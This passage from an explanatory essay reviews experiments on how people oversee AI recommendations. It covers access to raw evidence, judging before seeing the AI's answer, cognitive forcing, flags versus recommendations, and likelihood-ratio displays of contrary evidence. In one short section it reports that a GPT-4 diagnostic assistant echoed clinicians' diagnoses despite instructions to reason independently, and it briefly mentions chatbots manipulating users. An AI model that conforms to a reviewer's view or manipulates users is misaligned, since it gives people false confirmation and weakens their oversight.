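Sensitivity is about the same in all three rows. People who read about the model's uncertainty accepted slightly fewer of both the right and the wrong answers, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance. With or without an explanation, participants declined a wrong answer about 2.4 times as often as a right one. If every request for more research counted as overturning the answer, then by the break-even rule given earlier, they would improve only on an AI that is wrong more than 29% of the time.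 That assumption is too harsh, since more research takes time but may still lead to the right verdict. Still, the result shows that a reader with the evidence open can remain a fairly weak check.

The experiment cannot show how much the evidence itself helped, because Warren and colleagues made it available to everyone. Some people seem to have used the explanations in place of reading all the evidence. People without an explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, against 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Opening fewer documents did not clearly increase over-reliance, perhaps because the explanations quoted passages that readers could check against the source. Several participants said they had caught the AI misreading a document this way. People who trusted the system more relied on its explanations, while those who trusted it less went to the evidence.

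A pilot for the same study supports the argument about the effort of checking, although it was not designed to test it. The first few participants had unlimited time and had to say whether each claim was true. They often read the documents and ignored the AI, since the two short texts were enough to answer the question. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to make people engage with the system.

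### Having the image is not the same as examining it

Wrong AI advice misleads radiologists even though they usually have the raw evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a sham AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

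In a study published in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026, readers caught a median of 71% of cancers without help but only 39% when the AI had wrongly failed to flag them, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their eyes on those images less often and for shorter periods. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the test set had 60 mammograms, including 14 cases that the AI missed and 14 false alarms. Real screening has far fewer AI errors, so the drop there would not be the same size. But access to the raw evidence did not protect these readers, partly because they looked less closely when the AI flagged nothing.

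A 2026 study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in European Radiology tested whether an explanation can draw reviewers' attention back. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first without AI, then with an AI's category for how suspicious the image was, and then with the category plus a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the model. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's categories by one step. The radiologists followed a shifted category in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before giving their own, and changed a correct reading to match it in 33.9% when they saw it afterwards.

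With heatmaps, those two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%, so this kind of explanation roughly halved the damage, although the study has become known for Pesapane's remark that a confident algorithm can "make an error more persuasive". The heatmaps do not seem to have worked by making readers generally suspicious, because accuracy on the untouched cases was 90.1% with them, against 86.2% for unaided reading. The result fits Fok and Weld's argument, since a heatmap on a mammogram marks a spot that the radiologist can inspect at once.

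Several limitations weaken this result somewhat. The study had only six readers, all at one hospital, and half the images showed cancer. The heatmap readings apparently came last, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same images a third time. The researchers created the errors by altering the category. If the heatmap still came from the unaltered model, readers saw a sound heatmap next to a false category, whereas a model that makes its own mistake would probably produce a heatmap to match. A heatmap also helps little with a tumour the model never detected, which is the kind of error that misled readers in the eye-tracking study.

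### Summaries, flags and recommendations compared

If explanations are only a partial remedy, a designer might drop the recommendation and have the system organise the evidence instead. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 35 doctors and other clinicians who treat severely injured patients. Each worked through 12 simulated cases based on real children and decided whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They heard each case described aloud, as they would in the emergency room, and had 30 seconds afterwards to decide. In three cases they had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the findings and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display added a recommendation at the end, and a quarter of these recommendations were wrong.

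The researchers analysed 816 decisions. With the summary and the recommendation together, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times those without AI, a statistically significant gain. With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times those without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results do not show that recommendations work better than summaries, because the difference between the two AI displays was not significant and no group saw a recommendation without a summary.

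The timing of the answers also makes it doubtful that the recommendations caused most of the difference in accuracy. Many clinicians decided before the recommendation appeared. Final answers that they chose while the case was still playing were right 64% of the time in the recommendation cases and 55% in the summary-only cases, although the two displays were identical until the recommendation appeared. Few clinicians changed their answers after seeing a recommendation. Correct recommendations prompted 15 changes from a wrong answer to a right one, while 51 wrong answers stayed the same. Incorrect recommendations prompted two changes from right to wrong.

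Another worry about summaries is that reviewers who are on guard against a recommendation may accept a slanted summary without checking it. In answers to questions at the end of the experiment, many clinicians were wary of recommendations but tended to see the summary as neutral; one surgical resident expected it to be "pretty objective". But Mastrianni and colleagues had worked with clinicians to limit the display to the injuries relevant to the two decisions, which is sensible when people have seconds to read it but is still a selection. Another resident saw the risk that a summary might stress the wrong finding or play down something missing.

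The last step, turning a description into an instruction, has its own effect. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to respond to eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline by sending either medical help or the police. The researchers had trained one version of their AI to favour the police when the man in crisis was Black or Muslim. Some participants saw its output as a recommendation to call the police, while others saw the same information as a flag for risk of violence.

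Without AI, participants showed no detectable bias. With the biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for a Black man as for a white man, and 1.49 times as high for a Muslim as for someone whose religion the summary did not mention. Other participants showed similar gaps. With the biased flags, the gaps disappeared for both clinicians and other participants.

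This result may overstate the case for flags, because people may have ignored them. Among the non-clinicians, even the unbiased model's flags had no clear effect on decisions, so they lost any good advice the flags contained. Among clinicians, an unbiased flag raised the odds of calling the police by a factor of 1.57, while a biased one did not raise them. Clinicians may have been telling good advice from bad, though the margins of error overlap. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many calls that clinicians stopped believing it. The experiment also measured unequal treatment rather than correct decisions, so it does not give rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

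### Keeping the evidence available

None of these experiments involved a file that changes from week to week or a review that someone questions a year later. Outside the laboratory, an organisation has to preserve the evidence as well as display it. The findings above have four implications.

The first is a link from each statement in a summary to the exact passage, image or reading behind it, opening in the same window. Far more people opened everything in the fact-checking study (64%) than clicked on outside links (10% to 28%), which suggests that a small inconvenience deters many people from looking at the evidence.

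Reviewers also need *provenance*, a record of where each item came from, who produced it and when. Showing sources involves a trade-off. Warren and colleagues withheld the names of their sources because a familiar name can sway people regardless of content, but participants tried to guess the sources, and some took the presence of statistics as a sign of quality. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, which Warren and colleagues describe, listing sources was associated with lower over-reliance even though people opened them only about a quarter of the time, so people may have relied partly on the names instead of reading the sources. The case for showing the source seems much stronger for a reviewer in a hospital or a benefits office, who has to know whether an entry came from a doctor or a call centre. Provenance should also cover what the system did not receive, such as the old scan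 in the example above.

Organisations should keep the evidence and the model's output as the reviewer saw them, and record the model's version. Web pages disappear, which is one reason the fact-checking researchers stored copies. Patient records grow, so a blood test that arrives an hour after the decision can make a careful reviewer look negligent to anyone who reads the file later.

Finally, the system can record what the reviewer opened. Gaube and colleagues point to air traffic control, where systems log every action a controller takes, and to insulin pumps, whose event logs clinicians can study afterwards, although syncing errors sometimes leave gaps. Such a log gives more information than the bare confirmation that the EU AI Act accepts for face matches. It cannot prove that anyone read what they opened, as the eye-tracking results show, and staff who know about the log may open files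 only so that it records them doing so. The log is more reliable for identifying cases that were not checked, because someone who approved a case without opening any of the evidence did not check it.

### The overload objection

A hospital buys a tool like this because its radiologists have too much to read. If they must still go through all the raw evidence, the tool saves them no time, and a tired person facing a thousand-page file may do worse than one with a good summary. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens similarly warned against giving reviewers more data than anyone can take in. Warren and colleagues concede that their readers might have been less alert to evidence quoted out of context if the documents had been longer.

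The objection is a sound argument against requiring reviewers to read everything, but a weaker one against making everything available. Reviewers can leave most of the file closed most of the time, as long as they can quickly find the right part when something looks odd. AI output also adds to reading time. In the eye-tracking study, mammograms with four or more AI prompts took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for those with none.

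*Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) compares two kinds of feedback that an assistant can give people gathering information before a decision. Gist feedback gives the overall meaning of what they have found so far, and verbatim feedback gives the exact details. Support from the assistant made decisions more accurate, especially when uncertainty was high. People given the gist combined their information more efficiently and seemed to collect less unnecessary information, while people given the details explored more widely. A reviewer needs the gist to get through the day's cases and the details when a case is doubtful, which gives some support for putting a short summary on top with the sources directly beneath it.

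Reviewers can still miss evidence that the system never selected, because the links lead only to what the summary mentions. A list of everything in the file, with the items the model used marked, would at least show the reviewer that an earlier scan exists. The organisation could also ask reviewers to open one or two randomly chosen unused items in a sample of cases. None of the experiments above tried either measure, and both take time, which limits how many cases one person can review properly. If a tool saves time only when reviewers don't look at the evidence, its buyers should not count a reviewer's approval as a check.

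## Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who has read the AI's answer looks at the evidence with that answer in mind, even when all the evidence is easy to access. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the order of work. In *AI-first review*, the usual arrangement, the system shows its answer and the reviewer responds to it. In *human-first review*, the reviewer records a conclusion before seeing the AI's recommendation. Recording a conclusion first does not guarantee that it is independent.

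### What independence is worth

The reviewer's errors are statistically independent of the AI's if the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Neither has to be especially accurate for this to hold.

If the AI errs in 10% of cases, the reviewer errs in 20%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of cases. But if the reviewer errs in 70% of the cases that the AI gets wrong, like the reviewer in the earlier example who accepted 70 of 100 wrong recommendations, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of cases. The reviewer's overall error rate can be 20% either way, so testing the reviewer's accuracy alone would not reveal the difference. The table shows both situations for 1,000 cases with a yes-or-no answer.

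| | Independent errors | Reviewer errs in 70% of the AI's error cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 770 |
| Only the AI wrong | 80 | 30 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 180 | 130 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 70 |
| Total disagreements | 260 | 160 |
| Errors among the agreed cases | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | 70 of 840 (8.3%) |

With only two possible answers, a disagreement between the reviewer and the AI means that exactly one of them is wrong, so it is a useful warning. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 80 of the AI's 100 errors, and when they agree, the shared answer is wrong only 2.7% of the time. If their errors tend to fall on the same cases, they disagree on only 30 of the 100, and the shared answer is wrong 8.3% of the time. Agreement then provides little reassurance, because that rate is close to the AI's own error rate of 10%.

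A disagreement does not show who is wrong. If the reviewer's and the AI's errors are independent, the reviewer is wrong in 180 of the 260 disagreements. A reviewer who always kept their own answer would finish with 200 errors, and one who always gave way would finish with the AI's 100. To beat the AI, whoever settles the disagreements has to get more than 69% of them right, since always siding with the AI already achieves that. Getting 80% right would leave 72 errors in total. So an independent judgement helps only if people settle the disagreements well enough.

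The AI and the reviewer can also err on the same cases for reasons unrelated to who answers first. A blurred scan is hard for both to read, and if a clerk typed the wrong date of birth, both will work from it. Human-first review removes only the correlation between their errors that comes from the reviewer seeing the AI's answer.

### The procedure, and its forensic cousin

A full version of human-first review has four steps.

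1. The reviewer examines the raw evidence. The screen hides the AI's answer and anything that would give it away, such as a highlighted region.
2. The reviewer records a conclusion and a level of confidence, and the system locks the entry. A disagreement with someone who was 95% sure deserves different treatment from one with someone who was nearly guessing.
3. The system shows the AI's answer, with its explanation if it has one.
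4. The reviewer keeps or changes the conclusion and explains any change. A good explanation names something in the evidence that the reviewer had missed or misread.

If the fourth step requires an explanation only when reviewers change their answer, busy reviewers will tend to keep their original answer because it is less work. Asking for a one-sentence explanation whenever the reviewer and the AI disagree, whatever the reviewer then decides, avoids this.

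Forensic scientists have a similar procedure called Linear Sequential Unmasking, which the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015. It applies to comparisons, such as deciding whether a fingerprint from a crime scene came from a particular suspect. The examiner analyses the crime-scene print and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may then revise the first analysis, but only within limits and with a record of each change.

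The order in which examiners study fingerprints matters because a crime-scene print is often smudged while the suspect's is clear, and someone who has already studied the clear print tends to find its features in the smudged one. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to the Madrid train bombings after a computer search listed his print as a possible match. The examiners were in effect reviewing a machine's suggestion, and the US Justice Department's Inspector General later found that they had partly reasoned backwards, from Mayfield's print to the one from Madrid.

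A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print eventually, because it is half the evidence. An AI's answer is normally an opinion about evidence the reviewer already has, so withholding it for a few minutes does less harm. But the forensic limits on revising the first analysis would work badly for AI review. They make sense if later information mostly contaminates that analysis, whereas an AI that is right more often than the reviewer will mostly correct it. In the independent column of the table, a strict limit on changes would leave many of the reviewer's 180 errors uncorrected.

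### Experiments up to 2024

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked online workers to make predictions about pretrial release and lending. In the pretrial task, participants gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Some never saw a risk score, some saw one before they answered, and some answered first, then saw the score and could revise. Agudo and colleagues report that the people who answered first and then revised were the most accurate.

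The experiment gives no sign that answering first helps people recognise bad advice, even though its result seems to favour human-first review. Green and Chen found that under every arrangement participants were poor at judging the score's accuracy or their own, and did not rely on the score more when it performed better. People can become more accurate without this ability, because averaging two imperfect estimates often brings them closer to the truth.

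#### Three ways to make people think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the best-known test of cognitive forcing. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals and otherwise picked the wrong one. Some participants worked without it. Two groups saw its suggestion and an explanation at once, and one of these also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The remaining three groups had a forcing step:

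- *On demand*: the suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
- *Update*: the participant answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer. This is human-first review.
- *Wait*: a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion appeared.

The table gives results for choosing the ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the first two, given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and is only as precise as the rounded averages allow.

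| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%. It also seems to have led participants to reject some good advice, since they were right on about 67% of the questions the AI got right, down from 72%. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran the maze experiments, also criticise forcing for reducing reliance on correct predictions as well as incorrect ones. Participants still became slightly better at telling good advice from bad, though they remained poor at it. Their sensitivity rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, if every wrong answer on a question the AI got right counts as a rejection. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the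 AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the small loss on its right answers nearly cancelled the larger gain on its wrong ones.

The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. The groups may, however, have been too small to reveal a moderate difference. None of the steps brought people back to the 49% that participants scored on the same questions without AI. Some people in the update group presumably gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong suggestion.

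#### Good first judgements that people then abandon

The guilt experiments by Agudo and colleagues show this. In the first, people who judged the last case before seeing the AI's wrong assessment did much better than those who judged it afterwards. But the human-first group then had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, and the share with the correct verdict fell from 66% to 43% (from 49 of 74 people to 32). The AI-first group had scored 34% at the same step, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

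So at least 17 people recorded the right verdict and then changed it. Only 10 of the 74 ended up with the AI's answer, while 32 chose "medium" probability of guilt, which looks like an attempt to compromise.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, with the AI wrong in three. This time the researchers removed ambiguous testimony, so that the right verdict was obvious, and asked for a guilt rating from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment gave an average rating of 18, compared with 28 for those who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. In the cases where the AI was right, order made no significant difference. (In the first experiment the AI-first group had done much better on those cases, 63% to 35%, but that group had already received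 the correct advice.)

The two groups' final decisions were again almost the same. With the AI's assessment on screen, 31% of the human-first group and 30% of the AI-first group got all three misleading cases right. These figures may overstate the damage, because the final step offered only high, medium or low, and someone who had rated a defendant at 70 could reasonably call that medium.

In both experiments, human-first review protected the first judgement, but there is no clear sign that it protected the final decision. In Pesapane's study, wrong AI categories also misled breast radiologists about as often when they had given their own reading first. An organisation that keeps only the final answer therefore loses the independent judgement. For this reason, Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should judge first, the AI should give a second opinion, and someone else, such as an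 auditor or a committee, should settle the differences. Disagreements would then go to someone who has not just seen their own answer contradicted.

#### Specialists who hold on to their answer

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists looking for abnormalities in animals' X-rays with an AI tool. The radiologists saw the AI's findings either at the start or after recording a provisional decision. Those who recorded a decision first agreed with the AI less often, whether its advice was right or wrong. Like the warning banner in the earlier example, this step made them more sceptical of the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad. They also rated the AI as less useful, although recording a provisional decision did not make them take longer.

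They also found that when radiologists who had decided first disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. The radiologists seem to have treated the disagreement as the AI's mistake, which is more worrying for the idea that disagreement can serve as an alarm. The sample was only nineteen people, but they were specialists doing their normal work, so the result is harder to dismiss than one from another online experiment.

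### Trials with language models

Most of this research used simulated advice or narrow prediction tools. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (preprint 2025; npj Digital Medicine 2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues varied when clinicians consulted a customised version of GPT-4, which could discuss a case and criticise their reasoning. Seventy clinicians diagnosed written cases with the AI as a first opinion, with the AI as a second opinion after giving their own, or with conventional resources only. In both AI arrangements, the system also produced a synthesis comparing the clinician's answers with its own.

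According to a summary of the trial by Everett and colleagues, the clinicians scored 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second and 75% with conventional resources. The preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, reports that the difference of 3.0 percentage points between the two orders was not statistically significant. Having the AI clearly helped, but the order made little or no difference. These are overall scores, so they don't show what clinicians did when the AI was wrong.

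The trial also found a problem that older systems do not have. When the clinician went first, the AI's output followed the clinician's, even though the researchers had instructed the AI to reason independently. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports on a sample of 58 cases from the trial. All three of the clinician's initial diagnoses matched the AI's in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

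The reviewer's opinion can also anchor the AI's answer. A fixed formula such as RisCanvi never receives that opinion, but a chatbot does if the reviewer types it into the same conversation. If the chatbot then agrees, that is very weak evidence that the reviewer is right, but the reviewer may take it as confirmation. To prevent this, the system should generate and store the AI's answer before passing on any of the reviewer's conclusions, then show the reviewer that answer at the third step.

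#### Getting people to use good advice

Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, found a large advantage for answering before consulting AI. They gave 130 people in Britain two well-known puzzles. In the usual version of the first, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The second was the Monty Hall problem, about whether to switch doors on a game show. One group had no help, another could consult ChatGPT from the start through three ready-made prompts, and a third could answer alone first and then answer again with the same prompts available.

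Participants without ChatGPT answered 33% of the questions correctly, and those who had it from the start answered 49% correctly. Those who tried the questions alone first got 38% right on that attempt and 67% after using ChatGPT. They also wrote 52 prompts, compared with 26 from the group that had ChatGPT from the start, though the two groups were nearly the same size. Hussein Keke and colleagues think that an initial attempt makes people notice the conflict between their intuition and the AI's answer.

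ChatGPT's answers in this experiment were always right, so someone who accepted all of them would have scored 100%, and the result doesn't show whether answering first helps people catch errors. It is evidence against the idea that answering first always makes people reject advice. But participants had to ask for help, and much of the benefit may have come from asking more often. That would not happen in an office where the recommendation appears automatically. The researchers also excluded 17 people whose statements about using ChatGPT did not match their recorded use of the prompts. This could have distorted the comparison, which depends heavily on who used the prompts.

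#### Where forcing did nothing

The least encouraging recent result comes from psychiatry. *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, 2026) tested three forcing interventions with 373 participants. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), the interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about the risk of violence, particularly among people who score low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort.

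In the crisis-hotline experiment described earlier, presenting biased advice as a flag instead of a recommendation did remove the gap between groups. The two experiments differ in other ways, so they don't establish that wording matters more than order. Still, making people pause cannot help much if they cannot tell from the case that the advice is biased. Each recommendation may look reasonable, and the bias appears only when someone compares many of them.

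Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a different kind of forcing, with similarly disappointing results. They built a tool that warns people when a chatbot is manipulating them, and tested it on 150 participants. Without warnings, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to each warning, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. Writing a response brought no visible benefit, and may have made the warnings less effective.

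Withholding part of the AI's reasoning is another form of forcing. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people suggested solutions to route-finding and grammar tasks with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations led to less reliance on wrong suggestions than no explanation, but full explanations worked better still, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues. In both tasks, as with the maze in the previous section, a full explanation makes the answer easy to check. When checking is easy, it makes little sense to encourage it by hiding material people need for it.

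### Objections to deciding first

Someone who has already committed to an answer may read the AI's answer looking for reasons to dismiss it. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists had more trust in an AI's recommendations for sorting patients, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgement.

A psychologist has some reason to trust the AI more when it agrees with them. In the independent column of the table at the start of this section, the AI is right in 97% of the cases where it agrees with the reviewer and in 69% of those where it disagrees. The psychologist goes wrong only by discounting the AI too heavily when it disagrees. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a computer's prediction.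 They changed their minds in only a minority of cases, but they knew the computer was right just 68% of the time, so they were not obviously being stubborn.

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that people keep their first answer. The veterinary radiologists kept theirs, but participants in the guilt experiments changed theirs after seeing the AI's. Either expertise or the tasks might explain the difference, since none of these experiments on the order of judgement gave experts and laypeople the same task.

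*Experts will reject good advice.* This is the most serious objection, because the AI is often better than the reviewer. In the same table, a reviewer who never changed their mind would make twice as many errors as the AI. Checking disagreements also takes more work per AI error found as the AI improves. If the AI were wrong in only 1% of cases and the reviewer still wrong in 20%, with independent errors, they would disagree in 206 of 1,000 cases, and the AI would be wrong in eight of those. Someone would have to examine about 26 disagreements to find each AI error. That may be worthwhile for prison sentences, but probably not for parking fines.

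Human-first review therefore makes most sense when the reviewer is about as accurate as the AI, or when a missed error does enough damage to justify many unnecessary second looks. In other cases, an organisation could ask reviewers to judge a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's answer. This is similar to the Dutch regulator's suggestion to compare decisions staff make with and without the algorithm.

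In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants found the versions with forcing steps more complex, and they generally gave their worst ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance the most. Forcing also helped people with a high need for cognition (those who like thinking hard) more than others. On the questions that the AI got wrong, their rate of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11%, while the rate for people with a low need for cognition rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved at the easier half of the task, finding the right ingredient to remove. A design that mainly helps people who already like thinking hard does little for the least careful reviewers.

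Professionals might tolerate the extra step better than consumers. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Riva, a commentator who expects this in medicine and law but thinks users of consumer products will abandon anything that makes them work. Professionals usually can't abandon the system, but they can type the first plausible answer to get to the AI's. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that some researchers have found that forcing makes automation bias worse. It also mentions the fatigue doctors develop when systems interrupt them too often.

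*The reviewer may already know the answer.* A first judgement is not independent if the reviewer already has some idea of the AI's answer, as happens in many workplaces. A benefits officer who receives a list of people selected by an algorithm for fraud checks knows that it flagged all of them. Catalan officials rate the same prisoners every six months, so they may well remember the last result. An AI-written summary can steer a reader towards a conclusion without stating one. After a year with any system, a reviewer learns what it tends to recommend and may give its likely answer without seeing it. Almost none of the experiments could detect this last effect, because their participants were new to the AI and used it for less than a day.

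Designers can block some of these leaks by hiding old ratings until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, or by mixing randomly chosen cases into the list, as the Dutch regulator proposes. Other leaks result from the system's intended function. If an AI moves suspected brain bleeds to the top of a radiologist's list, a scan's position reveals the AI's assessment, and the hospital can't hide that without making urgent patients wait. It could place a few unflagged scans among the urgent ones, so that a position near the top no longer guarantees that the AI flagged the scan, but each one would slightly delay a patient who may be bleeding.

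## Showing contrary indicators and rival explanations

Reviewers often know or can guess the AI system's recommendation before they open a file. Designers can still display the case against the recommendation beside it. Many explanations list only what raised the model's score, so reviewers have to find for themselves whatever should have lowered it.

### What makes an indicator contrary

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to flag people who may be living with an undeclared partner. It flags a woman who says she lives alone. One in five of the people it flags has an undeclared partner, so the odds that she has one are 1 to 4 before anyone opens her file. The file contains three facts, and the office knows from past cases how common each one is (a real office would know this much less precisely).

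- A man's letters come to her address. This is 8 times as common among people with an undeclared partner as among people without one.
- Her water use has doubled, which is 5 times as common among people with an undeclared partner.
- A landlord confirms that the man lives in a flat across town. This is only 0.05 times as common, or in other words 20 times as common among people who are telling the truth.

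Each number is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of seeing the fact if the recommended conclusion is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the conclusion is false. A contrary indicator is a fact whose ratio is below 1. A fact with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way, even if it looks suspicious.

Multiplying ratios gets awkward in a long file, so statisticians add their logarithms instead. The result is called *weight of evidence*, a measure associated with the statistician I. J. Good. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a decision aid on it. For a hypothesis *h* and a fact *x*, the weight is

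woe(*h* | *x*) = log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. To combine several facts, one adds their weights to the logarithm of the opening odds. The table does this for the flagged woman, using base-10 logarithms.

| | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Running total | Odds | Probability of an undeclared partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
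| Before opening the file | | | −0.60 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Letters | 8 | +0.90 | +0.30 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Water use | 5 | +0.70 | +1.00 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Landlord's statement | 0.05 | −1.30 | −0.30 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

If the system shows the letters and the water bill but hides the landlord's statement, a reviewer who reasons perfectly will arrive at a 91% probability of fraud. With all three facts, the same reviewer arrives at 33%. Both facts shown are true, so checking them against their sources would not reveal the omission. Counting facts would not help either, since two of the three point towards fraud.

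The addition is correct only if the facts are independent, both among people with an undeclared partner and among people without one. They may well not be, and a system that ignores the links between them counts the same evidence twice. For example, a relative who comes to stay gets letters there and uses water, so the two signs could appear together in honest households. Suppose that once the letters have arrived, extra water use is about equally likely with or without an undeclared partner. The ratio for water use is then close to 1 instead of 5, and the probability is 67% without the landlord's statement and 9% with it.

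A display should distinguish "not checked" from "checked and found nothing", because only the second can be contrary evidence. If nobody has visited the woman's home, there is no finding to assign a likelihood ratio to, so the gap counts neither for nor against her. If an inspector visited and found no trace of a man, that would be a contrary indicator, because a visit would probably turn something up if a man lived there.

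A low confidence score isn't a contrary indicator either, because it describes the overall answer. A score of 33% can come from a few weak facts or, as here, from strong facts that conflict. A reviewer who sees the landlord's statement can ring the landlord, but one who sees only the score can do little except be cautious.

A rival explanation can weaken the supporting evidence even when the file contains nothing that counts against the recommendation. For example, the man might be a former partner who never redirected his post. The term "not *h*" in the formula covers all such explanations together, and the more common they are, the weaker the letters are as evidence.

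### Evidence in place of a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support*, wants systems to supply evidence for and against options instead of recommending one. He illustrates the difference with two friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always tells you which decision is right and then gives reasons, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. Prudence never tells you what to do. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

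Miller argues that most decision support nevertheless resembles Bluster, and that explanations haven't changed this. The usual explanation gives reasons why the recommended option is right and the others are worse. If the reviewer isn't convinced, it offers no reasons why another option might be right.

In his alternative, *evaluative AI*, the system may narrow the options to a manageable few, but it need not recommend one. The reviewer chooses an option to examine, and the system shows the evidence for and against it. The reviewer can then examine the others in the same way before deciding. Miller bases this on the psychologist Gary Klein's research into experts, who use intuition to find a few likely answers and then look for evidence on each. Good experts also look for evidence that would prove them wrong. Because there is no recommendation to follow or resist, Miller expects less over-reliance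 and less under-reliance.

The audience's preference for Prudence is weak evidence that the design works, because people don't always prefer what helps them most, as the experiment with meal photographs showed. Miller also limits his proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. A radiologist with a long list of scans makes decisions with high enough stakes but makes them too often to meet these conditions, as do most officials who work through lists of flagged people.

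*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a system is technically possible for images, using close-up photographs of skin lesions. The user picks one of seven diagnoses, and the program shows which features of the image, such as regular pigmentation, count for and against it. The underlying models classified test images about as well as the ordinary image classifiers they were built from. The study did not test whether the program helps doctors.

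### Two experiments with house prices

Le and colleagues had already tested the idea on people, with an easier subject. In the first experiment in *Towards the New XAI*, they showed 302 people from Britain, the United States and Australia 12 houses from a dataset on Ames, Iowa. For each house, participants saw six features: construction quality, age, location, fireplaces, kitchen quality and air conditioning. They judged whether the price was low, medium or high by dividing 100 points among the three. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about six of them, confident in three of those errors and unsure in the other three.

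Participants used one of three displays. The recommendation group saw the model's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. The explanation-only group saw the same evidence but not the prediction, so they had to work out which price band the evidence was about. The hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence for and against all three bands, but not the prediction.

The researchers scored the answers with the *Brier score*, which is the squared gap between a person's confidence in an answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. The last column of the table shows *d′*, calculated from the group averages.

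| Display | Brier score | Agreed with a wrong prediction | Disagreed with a right prediction | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 0.290 | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.28 |
| Explanation only | 0.295 | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.12 |
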